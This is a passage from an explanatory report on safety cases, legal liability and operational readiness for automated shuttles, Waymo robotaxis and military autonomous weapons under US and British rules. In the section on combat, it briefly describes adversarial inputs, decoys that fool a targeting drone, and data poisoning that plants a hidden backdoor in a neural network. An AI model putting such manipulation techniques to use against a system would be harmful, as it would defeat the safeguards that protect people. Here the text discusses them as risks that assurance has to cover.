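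The DMV's reasons were that the vehicles weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video that ended at the first stop, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that connection problems probably interfered and staff hadn't described the dragging aloud. Cruise has since admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

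The DMV gave both reasons, so this case doesn't show whether it would have suspended the permits over the misrepresentation alone. But the misrepresentation was a separate ground, and more braking tests couldn't have addressed it. It also undermined the rest of Cruise's evidence, because an agency that reads only a description of a safety case has to trust the company that wrote it.

Britain's Act will make it a criminal offence for regulated companies and applicants to give the minister information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety, or to fail to provide safety information when required. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel.

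Suppose the shuttle company applied to run in the evening and reported its detector's overall miss rate of 0.2%, but left out the five misses in 50 at dusk. The figure would be accurate, but a court could well find it misleading. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the missing information would have warned about. The individual the company nominated as responsible for the information can also be guilty, as can senior managers who went along with the offence. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence, and careful records would help them prove it.

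### What a safety case does for liability

The safety case doesn't determine who pays if the shuttle injures a cyclist. According to a legal overview published by Mondaq, in Great Britain the vehicle's insurer has primary liability for an accident that an automated vehicle causes, so the cyclist doesn't have to work out whether the software, the brakes or the depot was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover its money from whoever was responsible.

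If the cyclist's lawyers or the insurer then accuse the developer of carelessness, a safety case showing that the developer identified the hazard, tested for it and dealt with the findings is evidence of reasonable care. A court can still decide that the tests were inadequate or that a careful company would have fitted another sensor. Some claims don't depend on carelessness. Under British product liability law, for example, a producer can be liable for a defective product even if it took great care, so evidence of care may not help much.

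A safety case can also be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. A company that recorded poor detection at dusk and ran an evening service anyway has documented that it knew about the risk. Lawyers may therefore be tempted to tell engineers to record fewer doubts. That would make the case less useful for preventing injuries, and withholding the same information from a regulator could be an offence. It is safer to record the doubt along with what the company did about it.

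Stating an assumption of use in an assurance case also doesn't determine who is at fault. Suppose dirty sensors contributed to a crash, and the assurance case includes the assumption "staff clean the sensors before each day's service". This shows that the developer relied on the cleaning, but not that the operator agreed to do it or that the developer was entitled to rely on it. Those questions depend on the contract, the operator's legal duties and what each company knew.

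Excluding an outcome from a safety claim similarly does not necessarily free a company from legal responsibility for it. The shuttle's top claim excludes obstruction of emergency vehicles, which is a good way to define what the evidence covers. But under the British Act, the minister can order the company responsible for a vehicle to make amends if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction that causes road users loss, inconvenience or annoyance. Road users include public servants working on the road, such as a fire crew stuck behind a stranded shuttle.

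### Legal facts that technical evidence can support

A technical case can still contribute a good deal to legal decisions, provided its author separates the facts from the decision.

| Legal question | What the technical case can supply | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk of traffic infractions acceptably low? | Test results, with an upper bound on the rate | The minister's judgement |
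| Is the fleet running approved software in the approved area? | Version records and location logs | The terms of the permission |
| Did a shuttle run a red light last Tuesday? | The recorded position, speed and signal | A finding by the regulator or a court |
| Is the company of good repute and financially sound? | Nothing | The minister's judgement |
| Has the franchising body consented? | Nothing | Its written answer, or the end of the six weeks |
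| Who finally pays for an injury? | Evidence about the cause | Agreement between the parties, or a court |

Suppose the shuttles meet 3,000 red lights in testing and stop at all of them. At 95% confidence, they run no more than about one red light in 1,000. In service, the fleet covers 2,000 km a day. If the 12 km route has six sets of lights and half are red when a shuttle arrives, the fleet meets 500 red lights a day. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would run a red light every two days on average. The engineers can report all of this, and the company would be wise to do so before the minister's advisers work it out.

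Sometimes the test itself depends on a legal interpretation. British drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. The shuttle's log can show that it crossed the line, that the road was clear, and that the lorry ahead was moving at 0.3 km/h, but whether that lorry counts as stationary is a question of law. The company should get a lawyer's written answer before its engineers turn the rule into a pass criterion, and record that answer in the assurance case as an assumption, because a court could later disagree.

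## Readiness to run the service

Even if the shuttle company has a sound assurance case and a valid permit, someone still has to decide whether to start the service as planned. The depot may have hired cleaners without training them, or the fire brigade may not know how to move a stalled shuttle. Either problem would be a good reason to wait, even though the case and the permit would stay the same.

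For the shuttle, operational readiness means having trained staff on every shift, well-maintained brakes, clean sensors, remote assistants who answer in time, an arrangement with the emergency services, and a quick way to stop the service.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* notes that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a new release. They work for Waymo, so the paper is good evidence of what the company intends to check but much weaker evidence of how well it does so.

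### Waymo's twelve criteria

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed every hazard in scope and verified the resulting safety measures |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each known weakness, and how bad the result would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement, and the risk from any it fails |
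| Collision avoidance testing | How it handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Predicted rates of improper stops, strandings and slowing, compared with targets |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and predicted rates of compliance |
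| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, using results from all the criteria |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every bug in scope, judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed each remaining risk above "very low", and staff have resolved it on time |
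| Field safety | Whether monitoring can find new risks in service and trigger action, including suspension |

Waymo's decision-makers weigh the results qualitatively rather than combining them into a single score, because the company considers a fully quantitative total unachievable at present. No criterion formally outranks the others. One bad indicator seldom stops a release, although single events have blocked deployments.

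Waymo's staff set or reconfirm the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax a target after a disappointing result. But the paper doesn't include the targets, so an outsider can't tell whether Waymo would accept one stranded car a day in a city or fifty. Weighing the results qualitatively also lets a board under commercial pressure decide that eleven good results make up for one bad one. A shuttle company that copied the method should write down in advance which results would stop the launch regardless of the others.

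As part of approval, Waymo also decides which conditions to include (such as denser fog), how quickly to install the release across the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how to divide those miles between cities. Capping the mileage limits the harm an undiscovered flaw can cause.

### Who approves a release

Each evaluation method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and then the release, and is accountable for the whole process. A separate team writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks that team's work for bias. All of these people are inside the company.

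If a risk remains above "very low" after engineers have reduced it, it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline and needs its own review and approval. Favarò and colleagues give no equivalent rule for disagreements between people. Suppose the owner of collision avoidance testing thinks a release isn't ready, but the steering committee recommends it anyway. Senior leaders can question the owner directly, but the paper doesn't give the owner a veto or require the board to see a written objection.

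The shuttle company should decide how to handle specialists' objections before any arise. A specialist who objects could write down why, and the objection could go unedited to the person making the final decision, who would have to record a reason for overruling it.

Waymo's earlier account, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), dates from when the company had driven only 74,000 miles without a driver. The paper describes many of the same methods and a Safety Board of executives from safety, engineering and product. It describes readiness as an ordered examination of the results combined with "careful safety and engineering judgment". The twelve criteria, which Waymo first published in 2025, make that judgement easier to check, at least for somebody who can see the targets.

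The 2020 account also describes on-call engineers who could restrict all or part of the fleet at any hour. The shuttle company needs someone with the same authority, because a fault outside office hours can't wait for a board meeting.

Favarò and colleagues state that their criteria aren't sufficient by themselves, because the criteria depend on processes, staff and tools that the paper doesn't describe, and the methods are still changing. For the shuttle company, the most important omission is operations. Waymo holds separate reviews of operational readiness and incident management, but the paper gives almost no detail on how those reviews work.

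There is little outside assessment to fill the gap. According to The Verge, Waymo announced in November 2025 that its remote assistance programme had passed an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company. Whatever that audit covered, the programme was overwhelmed a month later. In 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that number, an outsider can't work out whether a company has enough remote staff.

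### How many remote assistants the shuttle needs

The shuttle's claim assumes that a remote assistant responds to each request within 10 seconds. Suppose each of the 20 shuttles sends a request once every two hours, and a call lasts three minutes on average. The fleet then makes 10 requests an hour, which take 30 minutes to handle. One assistant would be busy only half the time, but a shuttle that sent a request during another call would have to wait.

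Erlang C, a formula from telephone engineering, gives the chance of waiting. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that call times follow an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few long ones. Let a be the average workload, here 10 × 3/60 = 0.5, and c the number of assistants. Then:

X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c - a)

P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c-1)/(c-1)! + X)

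P(wait longer than t) = P(wait) × e^(-(c - a)t/s)

Here s is the average call time, 180 seconds, and t is 10 seconds. With two assistants, X is 0.125 × 2/1.5 = 0.167, so the chance of waiting at all is 0.167/1.667, or 10%. The last line multiplies this by e^(-1.5 × 10/180), which is 0.92, giving 9.2%.

| Assistants on duty | Requests that wait at all | Requests that wait over 10 seconds | Late responses in a ten-hour day |
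|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 49 |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 9 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.18% | 0.15% | 0.15 |

If the company wants 99% of responses within 10 seconds, three assistants narrowly miss the target, so it needs four. The formula slightly overestimates delays for a small fleet, since a shuttle that is already waiting can't send another request. After correcting for this, about 1% of responses would still take longer than 10 seconds with three assistants, which leaves no margin.

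Even with four assistants, a response would be late about once a week. The assumption in the claim covers "each request", and no affordable staffing level can guarantee a timely response to every one. The company should change the assumption to 99% of requests, and the technical case then has to show that a shuttle stays safe when a response is late.

To keep four assistants on duty, the operator also needs more than four on the rota. If each has a 5% chance of being absent, independently of the others, a rota of four is fully staffed only 81% of the time, while a rota of five has at least four people present 98% of the time. When only three turn up, the operator can still meet the target by running 18 shuttles instead of 20. With two, it can run six.

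The company should measure the request rate again after every software release. If a more cautious release doubled the rate of requests for help, four assistants would be late for 1.7% of requests and would no longer meet the target. The engineers might consider the release an improvement and not think to tell the person who writes the rota.

A quick answer can also be wrong. The Markey report cites a federal investigation into a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The report also raises concerns about transmission delays, which average 0.15 seconds for Waymo's American assistants and 0.25 seconds for its overseas ones. A tenth of a second matters a lot if someone is steering remotely, but very little if an assistant is answering a query from a stationary vehicle. Training and queues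 seem much more important in that case.

### When every vehicle asks at once

Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 20 shuttles ask for help together. Four get an answer immediately. After that, an assistant becomes free every 45 seconds on average, so the last shuttle waits about 12 minutes. Even with 19 assistants, there would be a 35% chance that the twentieth shuttle waited more than 10 seconds. The company can't solve this by hiring, so it needs shuttles that can handle dark traffic lights without help, an instruction that staff can send to the whole fleet, and a rule for stopping the service before the queue builds up.

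On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and hadn't yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

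*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, gives the city's account. Waymo's 829 vehicles in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of cases, the vehicle eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the count can't show whether each vehicle needed the help it received.

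Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters sent to the substation had to move a Waymo out of the way.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of 62 manual retrievals, some by tow truck, and two other cases where first responders had to move a car. The city counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved automated vehicles, and it expects its records to be incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency.

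Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the main cause, though cars that needed fewer confirmations would have put less load on the operation. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 vehicles. If it had as many in December, simultaneous requests from all 829 vehicles would have meant about 12 requests per assistant, not counting those from other cities.

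An average rate of strandings wouldn't reveal the risk of many vehicles being stranded at once. Twenty strandings spread over a month would hardly affect the shuttle's route, but twenty in one afternoon could close it, and the monthly rate would be the same. The shuttle company should therefore set a separate limit on how many vehicles can be stranded at the same time.

In 2020, Webb, Smith and colleagues wrote that Waymo's cars didn't need remote help for anything safety-critical or sensitive to delay. That may be true of avoiding a collision, but it wasn't true when the patient was waiting for the ambulance.

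Stopping the service didn't clear the streets either. Waymo suspended it at 5:55 pm, but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may have to free particular vehicles first. Assistants who treat each request separately could miss this. All 20 shuttles share one 12 km route, so the order in which staff free them would matter even more.

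There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers handling an earlier emergency spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The city now wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. The shuttle company could easily run such an exercise by having all 20 vehicles send help requests at once on a quiet Sunday and timing the responses.

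Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had updated its software, revised its response to power cuts and improved staffing for major incidents. It couldn't say how many staff it had added and wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software.

### Vehicles in the way of emergency services

Waymo's vehicles have also caused problems when there was no power outage. On 1 March 2026, one blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) includes this among public incidents where an automated vehicle did harm or caused obstruction by stopping. Engineers call the stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but the name refers mainly to the risk of a crash. A shuttle that stops across a fire station's entrance is unlikely to hit anyone, but someone may die because it delayed the fire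 crew.

Rules give little guidance on what should happen after an automated vehicle stops itself. Kröger and Brettin's *Automated vehicles*, a 2026 paper on private cars that have stopped themselves, lists nearly 30 possible reasons for stopping. European rules let such a vehicle move again once it or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for cases where the cause can't be removed. They also expect operators to make mistakes when a demanding problem suddenly follows hours with little to do. The shuttle company has to write the missing instructions itself and practise them.

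Recovery of a stalled vehicle can fail for ordinary reasons. The New York Times' *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that before the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, several stalled Waymos ran out of battery and tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic. Clearing them took two hours. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six emergencies in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo.

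The American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the argument that they are rare edge cases. It told developers to concentrate resources on the problem, said it would schedule meetings by the end of that month, and threatened enforcement against those that didn't address significant safety concerns.

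A system that works as built but isn't good enough has a "functional insufficiency", which NHTSA treats as a design problem. A shuttle company can't leave flares, fire hoses and police hand signals entirely to its remote assistants. It has to add tests with them to its technical case, and separately make sure that somebody answers when a police officer calls.

On 30 July, NHTSA opened a public docket for new guidance on emergency responders and remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A bill in Congress would go further by requiring hotlines and setting enforceable performance standards. California has required since July 2026 that first responders who call an operator be able to reach a person within 30 seconds.

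To meet such a rule, the shuttle company should staff the hotline separately instead of assigning it to its four remote assistants, because an emergency increases demand for the hotline and remote assistance at the same time. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the same surge of requests for delays in both services.

### A checklist for opening day

In this table, "proves" means the technical case has adequate evidence for the item, within its stated limits. The operator then has to check that today's service is within those limits.

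| Technical case | Item | Check before opening |
|---|---|---|
| Proves | The braking channel stops a full shuttle in time on a wet road | Every shuttle has the 11-metre threshold and has passed its latest brake inspection |
| Proves | The tested release meets its collision claim on the route in daylight | All the shuttles run that release, and the light sensor that ends the service works |
| Proves | A shuttle can finish safely if snow starts or the light fades | Staff know where passengers will get off and how they will get home |
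| Assumes | Remote assistants respond within 10 seconds | Four trained assistants are on duty, or the fleet is smaller |
| Assumes | The sensors are clean | A trained cleaner has signed for each shuttle this morning |
| Assumes | The map matches the street | Someone has checked the route since the last roadworks |
| Never addresses | First responders can reach the company | A test call at a busy time reaches a person within 30 seconds |
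| Never addresses | People can move a dead shuttle | Fire crews have practised, and a recovery truck can get there in heavy traffic |
| Never addresses | A passenger falls asleep or becomes ill | Staff know how to check on the passenger and when to call an ambulance |
| Never addresses | Someone can stop the service | A named person on each shift can stop it without asking, and has rehearsed clearing the road |

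The item about sleeping passengers matters because, as Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (2026) reports, Austin's dispatchers treat a call about one as a possible heart attack if the remote assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing. Only about 3% of these passengers need to go to hospital. A shuttle attendant at the last stop could deal with most of the others by knocking on the window.

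The operator should recheck the daily items each morning, and someone other than the person responsible for opening on time should sign the list. If an assumption fails, the operator can run fewer shuttles, provided the safety argument covers that, or wait until somebody has cleaned the sensors.

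## Military systems: legal review, command authority and release to service

If the shuttle's sensors are dirty, its operator can leave it in the depot, and the worst result is probably annoyed passengers. A military commander who keeps a system out of use may leave a ship undefended against a missile. Some military systems are also built to destroy things, so nobody can argue that they are harmless.

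Armed forces usually divide responsibility for approving and using an autonomous weapon among four groups. Safety assessors judge whether it works as intended without endangering its own side or bystanders. Lawyers review whether it is lawful, senior officials decide whether to develop and field it, and a commander decides on each use. Each group knows things that the others don't. For example, a commander may see a school bus parked beside a drone's target, which the engineers who tested the drone couldn't have known about, but can't check how its software learned to recognise targets.

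### What a weapon review asks

Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

Tests can inform most of the questions in a review without settling them.

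| Legal question | What tests can supply | What needs legal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon? | What the weapon does, such as whether its laser blinds people | Whether it falls under the ban |
| Does it cause unnecessary suffering? | The injuries it typically causes | Whether a military purpose justifies them |
| Can its user aim it at a specific military target? | Error rates, reliability and predictability in stated conditions | Whether these are good enough for the intended use |
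| Can its user limit its effects? | Blast radius, flight time and how reliably it shuts down | Whether the limits satisfy the law |
| Would a particular attack be proportionate? | An estimate of the likely damage | Whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage |

The last question mostly falls to the commander, because the answer depends on the circumstances of each attack.

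Suppose an army wants a drone that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and attacks any it finds. In tests, the drone recognises 95% of air-defence vehicles and mistakes 10 of 2,000 civilian trucks for them, a false identification rate of 0.5% (95% confidence interval about 0.24% to 0.92%).

In a desert area with 20 air-defence vehicles and 10 trucks, the drone would on average correctly identify 19 targets and mistake 0.05 trucks for targets, so about one identification in 380 would be wrong. On a motorway with two air-defence vehicles and 2,000 trucks, it would correctly identify 1.9 targets and mistake 10 trucks for targets, so 84% of its identifications would be wrong. A reviewer could reasonably approve the drone for the desert and rule out the motorway, but would need to know what other vehicles are present in each place as well as the test result.

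A drone's measured rate of correct identification can't make an attack lawful. If a drone correctly identifies an air-defence vehicle parked against a block of flats, the commander still has to judge whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying it. That advantage may be large an hour before friendly aircraft fly over and small a week later. Attacking a crew that had surrendered would be unlawful even if the drone never misidentified a vehicle.

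A false identification doesn't automatically make an attack unlawful either, since legality depends on what the commander could reasonably have expected from the information available. But a commander who had seen the 84% figure and still launched over the motorway could hardly argue that the result was unexpected.

### Approval under US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If the operator has chosen the targets, the weapon is only semi-autonomous. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a chosen target, but a particular model of tank does not. A drone could therefore change category because of what its operator tells it to look for, with no change to its hardware.

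Autonomous weapons generally go through these steps:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the design with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
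2. Engineers verify the hardware and software and test the system in realistic conditions, including against an adversary who takes countermeasures. They also have to show that they can reprogram it quickly.
3. Before fielding, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the Vice Chairman check the test results, training and monitoring arrangements. Lawyers must have completed the full review by then.
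4. In service, commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its testing, training and approval. If its algorithms, mission, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, it needs both senior reviews again.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and certain operator-supervised defensive systems, such as a gun that picks out and shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship. These weapons still need testing and legal review.

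The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The duties to test the weapon and review its legality also appear elsewhere in the directive, so on a literal reading a waiver doesn't remove them. Congress has considered a provision that would require the secretary to report each waiver to Congress within 30 days and explain the reason, according to ETO, a research project that tracks AI legislation.

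The directive requires the department to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. A weapon that never engaged targets would therefore not meet the requirement. The shuttle can lower its collision risk by stopping in uncertain situations, but a weapon that did the same might be useless, and an enemy could exploit this behaviour.

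### American changes in 2025 and 2026

The January 2023 text was still current in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable, and the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

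People disagree about how much the update should change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions because people routinely confuse them. CSIS wants to treat the whole chain of software and people, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Suppose an AI model picks a building from satellite images, and an officer who has 20 seconds to decide fires an ordinary missile at it. The missile isn't autonomous under the current definition, so the strike could avoid the senior reviews even though the model's error rate matters as much as it would in a drone.

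NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that an unpublished April 2026 revision of the military's targeting doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement goes further than the directive, since "appropriate" human judgement doesn't necessarily mean approving each target.

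Under a memorandum of 28 September 2026, one task force coordinates safety reviews of the department's weapons for shooting down drones and has a role in their legal reviews, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles*. Coordination can save months if two offices are waiting for the same test report, but it becomes a problem if the people responsible for speed can also pressure a lawyer who has doubts.

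Projects may also not follow written requirements in practice. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but an assurance case should assume monitoring only if someone knows it will happen.

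### Approval under Britain's JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers much more than weapons and can apply, for example, to a language model used in personnel work. The level of approval it requires depends on risk, whereas the American directive starts from what the weapon can do without an operator.

A project team must take legal advice at the start and at later relevant stages. For a new weapon, this must include the Article 36 review. The team also assesses ethical risk at the start, and the level of risk determines who approves the project. The ministry's second permanent secretary, or exceptionally a minister, decides on severe and critical risks. Major risks need defence-wide oversight, and individual organisations such as the Navy handle the rest.

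During verification and testing, the team must define the conditions in which the AI will operate, set performance targets, and show that the system meets them with a confidence that matches the consequences of failure. It must also show how the system responds to foreseeable inputs outside its design. When the system passes from development into use, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk.

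The approval level depends on residual risk, which the team rates on the assumption that every control works. Suppose a team rates the risk of its armed drone as severe without a remote override and moderate with one. With the lower rating, the decision might not go to the top of the ministry, even though an enemy could jam the override. AI used to apply physical force gets "special attention", which should help, but a reviewer should still ask for the override's test results under jamming before accepting the lower rating.

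Each defence organisation has since named a senior officer for the role, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry described JSP 936 as in many ways an ideal end state, because many supporting tools were still in development. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the policy. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years. A review of the November 2024 version is now due, so suppliers should check for a newer one.

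When the military buys a civilian robot, JSP 936 also requires the team to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the robot was designed for and those it will face in service, and to test for any loss of performance. Suppose the army bought the shuttle to carry supplies. The shuttle stops for every pedestrian, which is a safety feature on its original route, but near a front line an enemy could use a mannequin to stop a convoy.

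### Uncrewed naval vessels

Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so an uncrewed vessel that surveys the seabed doesn't need its approvals, even though the vessel may weigh several tonnes and operate in the same waters as fishing boats.

Classification societies, private bodies that write technical rules for ships and check compliance, have started to grade autonomy. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) describes how DNV's class notations specify a mode of operation, from remote control to full autonomy. Lloyd's Register grades autonomy from 0 to 6. Britain's Defence Maritime Regulator uses levels of control from 0 to 5, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) uses degrees from 1 to 4. A navy that orders a "level 4" vessel should name the scale, because 4 means full autonomy on the IMO's scale but not on Lloyd's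 Register's or the Defence Maritime Regulator's.

The IMO's code for autonomous ships was still under development in June 2025, when Barker and colleagues expected a mandatory version by 2032. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary version first, so developers should check its current status. The mandatory code probably won't bind navies directly, because the IMO's main safety convention exempts warships, but navies can choose to follow the code.

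*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes the Royal Navy's existing system, which assures the machine and its crew separately. Equipment authorities argue in a safety case that a vessel is "safe to operate" and obtain certification from the Naval Authority. Training authorities ensure that people can "operate safely". The commanding officer is responsible for the vessel and crew together and can accept minor risks from breaking the normal rules. Major risks go to more senior "duty holders", a role that British defence created after the Nimrod Review.

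A vessel that navigates itself doesn't fit either route. Training authorities know how to teach sailors but not how to check a neural network's training data, and equipment authorities can't assess the vessel's decisions with the methods they usually use for software. Spayne and colleagues propose a third judgement, that the vessel is "safe to operate itself safely". The vessel would start with interim accreditation and earn full accreditation through a long record of reliable use.

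Collecting enough evidence that serious collisions are rare could take a small fleet years. Three vessels that each spend 100 days a year at sea accumulate 300 vessel-days annually. Showing with 95% confidence that serious collisions happen no more than once in 1,000 vessel-days would require about 3,000 vessel-days without one, which would take this fleet about ten years.

Spayne and colleagues also interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry, and most of them confused automated systems with autonomous ones. Some developers had removed manual controls, then had to put them back or abandon trials. Spayne and colleagues concluded in 2024 that buying systems meant to be autonomous most of the time was not yet viable. Their proposed model was still being validated, so that conclusion is more an informed opinion than a finding. Better AI since then wouldn't by itself settle who is competent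 to assess it.

Barker and colleagues report that most trials of autonomous vessels have relied on case-by-case arguments within narrow limits. As with machinery, established standards don't fit AI well, and detailed methods for setting safety requirements for AI components are underdeveloped. A vessel may also change modes during a voyage. Four modes allow 12 possible changes, and each could fail in its own way. For example, a remote operator might take over one second before a collision.

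The navy must still decide for itself whether a certified vessel is ready for a mission. Suppose the survey vessel has a class notation for remote control and a valid Naval Authority certificate, and a commander wants to send it close to a hostile coast. Both documents may remain valid while the enemy jams the radio link. The commander has to decide whether the survey is worth the risk of a collision or capture, and whether a recovery ship can get there.

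### Whether a technical case can cover combat

One view is that tight limits and human command are enough. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for more input. JSP 936 uses limits of place, time or function to make risks easier to quantify. The ministry thinks it much more likely than not that a concept could eventually be delivered responsibly if developers follow its process. On this view, the technical case only needs to cover one kind of target in a small area for an hour, and the commander decides whether the battle at hand falls within those limits.

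Supporters can cite guns that defend ships against missiles. Few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at high speed, so the conditions for firing are narrow and an operator can watch for exceptions.

The opposing view is that an enemy will deliberately break the stated conditions. Dstl warns that altering an input too slightly for a person to notice can make an AI system give the wrong output, and that changing a small amount of data can plant a hidden backdoor in a neural network. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, partly because adversaries adapt.

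This objection undermines the statistics as well as the description of the conditions. The drone's 0.5% error rate came from tests on undisguised trucks. If an enemy discovers that a pole and a tarpaulin make a truck look like a missile launcher, it can fit them to 50 trucks, and the drone might attack nearly all of them. Another 20,000 tests on ordinary trucks would narrow the interval around 0.5% without revealing this weakness. The army would learn more by having its own experts try to fool the drone, but if they found no trick in two weeks, it still couldn't calculate the probability that the enemy would find one in two years.

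Human command is not a complete safeguard, because jamming can cut off the person who is supposed to intervene. The commander's most dependable control may be deciding before launch whether, when and where to send the weapon.

The objection is convincing against any general claim that a weapon will identify targets correctly in combat. It is much weaker against claims about limits that the enemy can't easily change. A drone with fuel for 20 km can't hit a town 30 km away, even if the enemy deceives its sensors. A boundary that depends on satellite navigation is less secure, because an enemy can fake the signal. Engineers can therefore support a claim about the worst the drone could do more easily than one about how often it will identify targets correctly. A commander who knows the drone's maximum range can then find out who lives within it.

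Even a narrow claim about recognising targets may soon be out of date. The American directive partly accounts for this by requiring a new review when expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. But suppose the enemy changes its decoys every two weeks, while retraining and retesting the drone takes four. The commander must then choose between software tested against old decoys and software that nobody has finished testing. Using either might be justified in an emergency, but the commander should know that the test results don't cover that use.

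## Handing the claim over and keeping it valid

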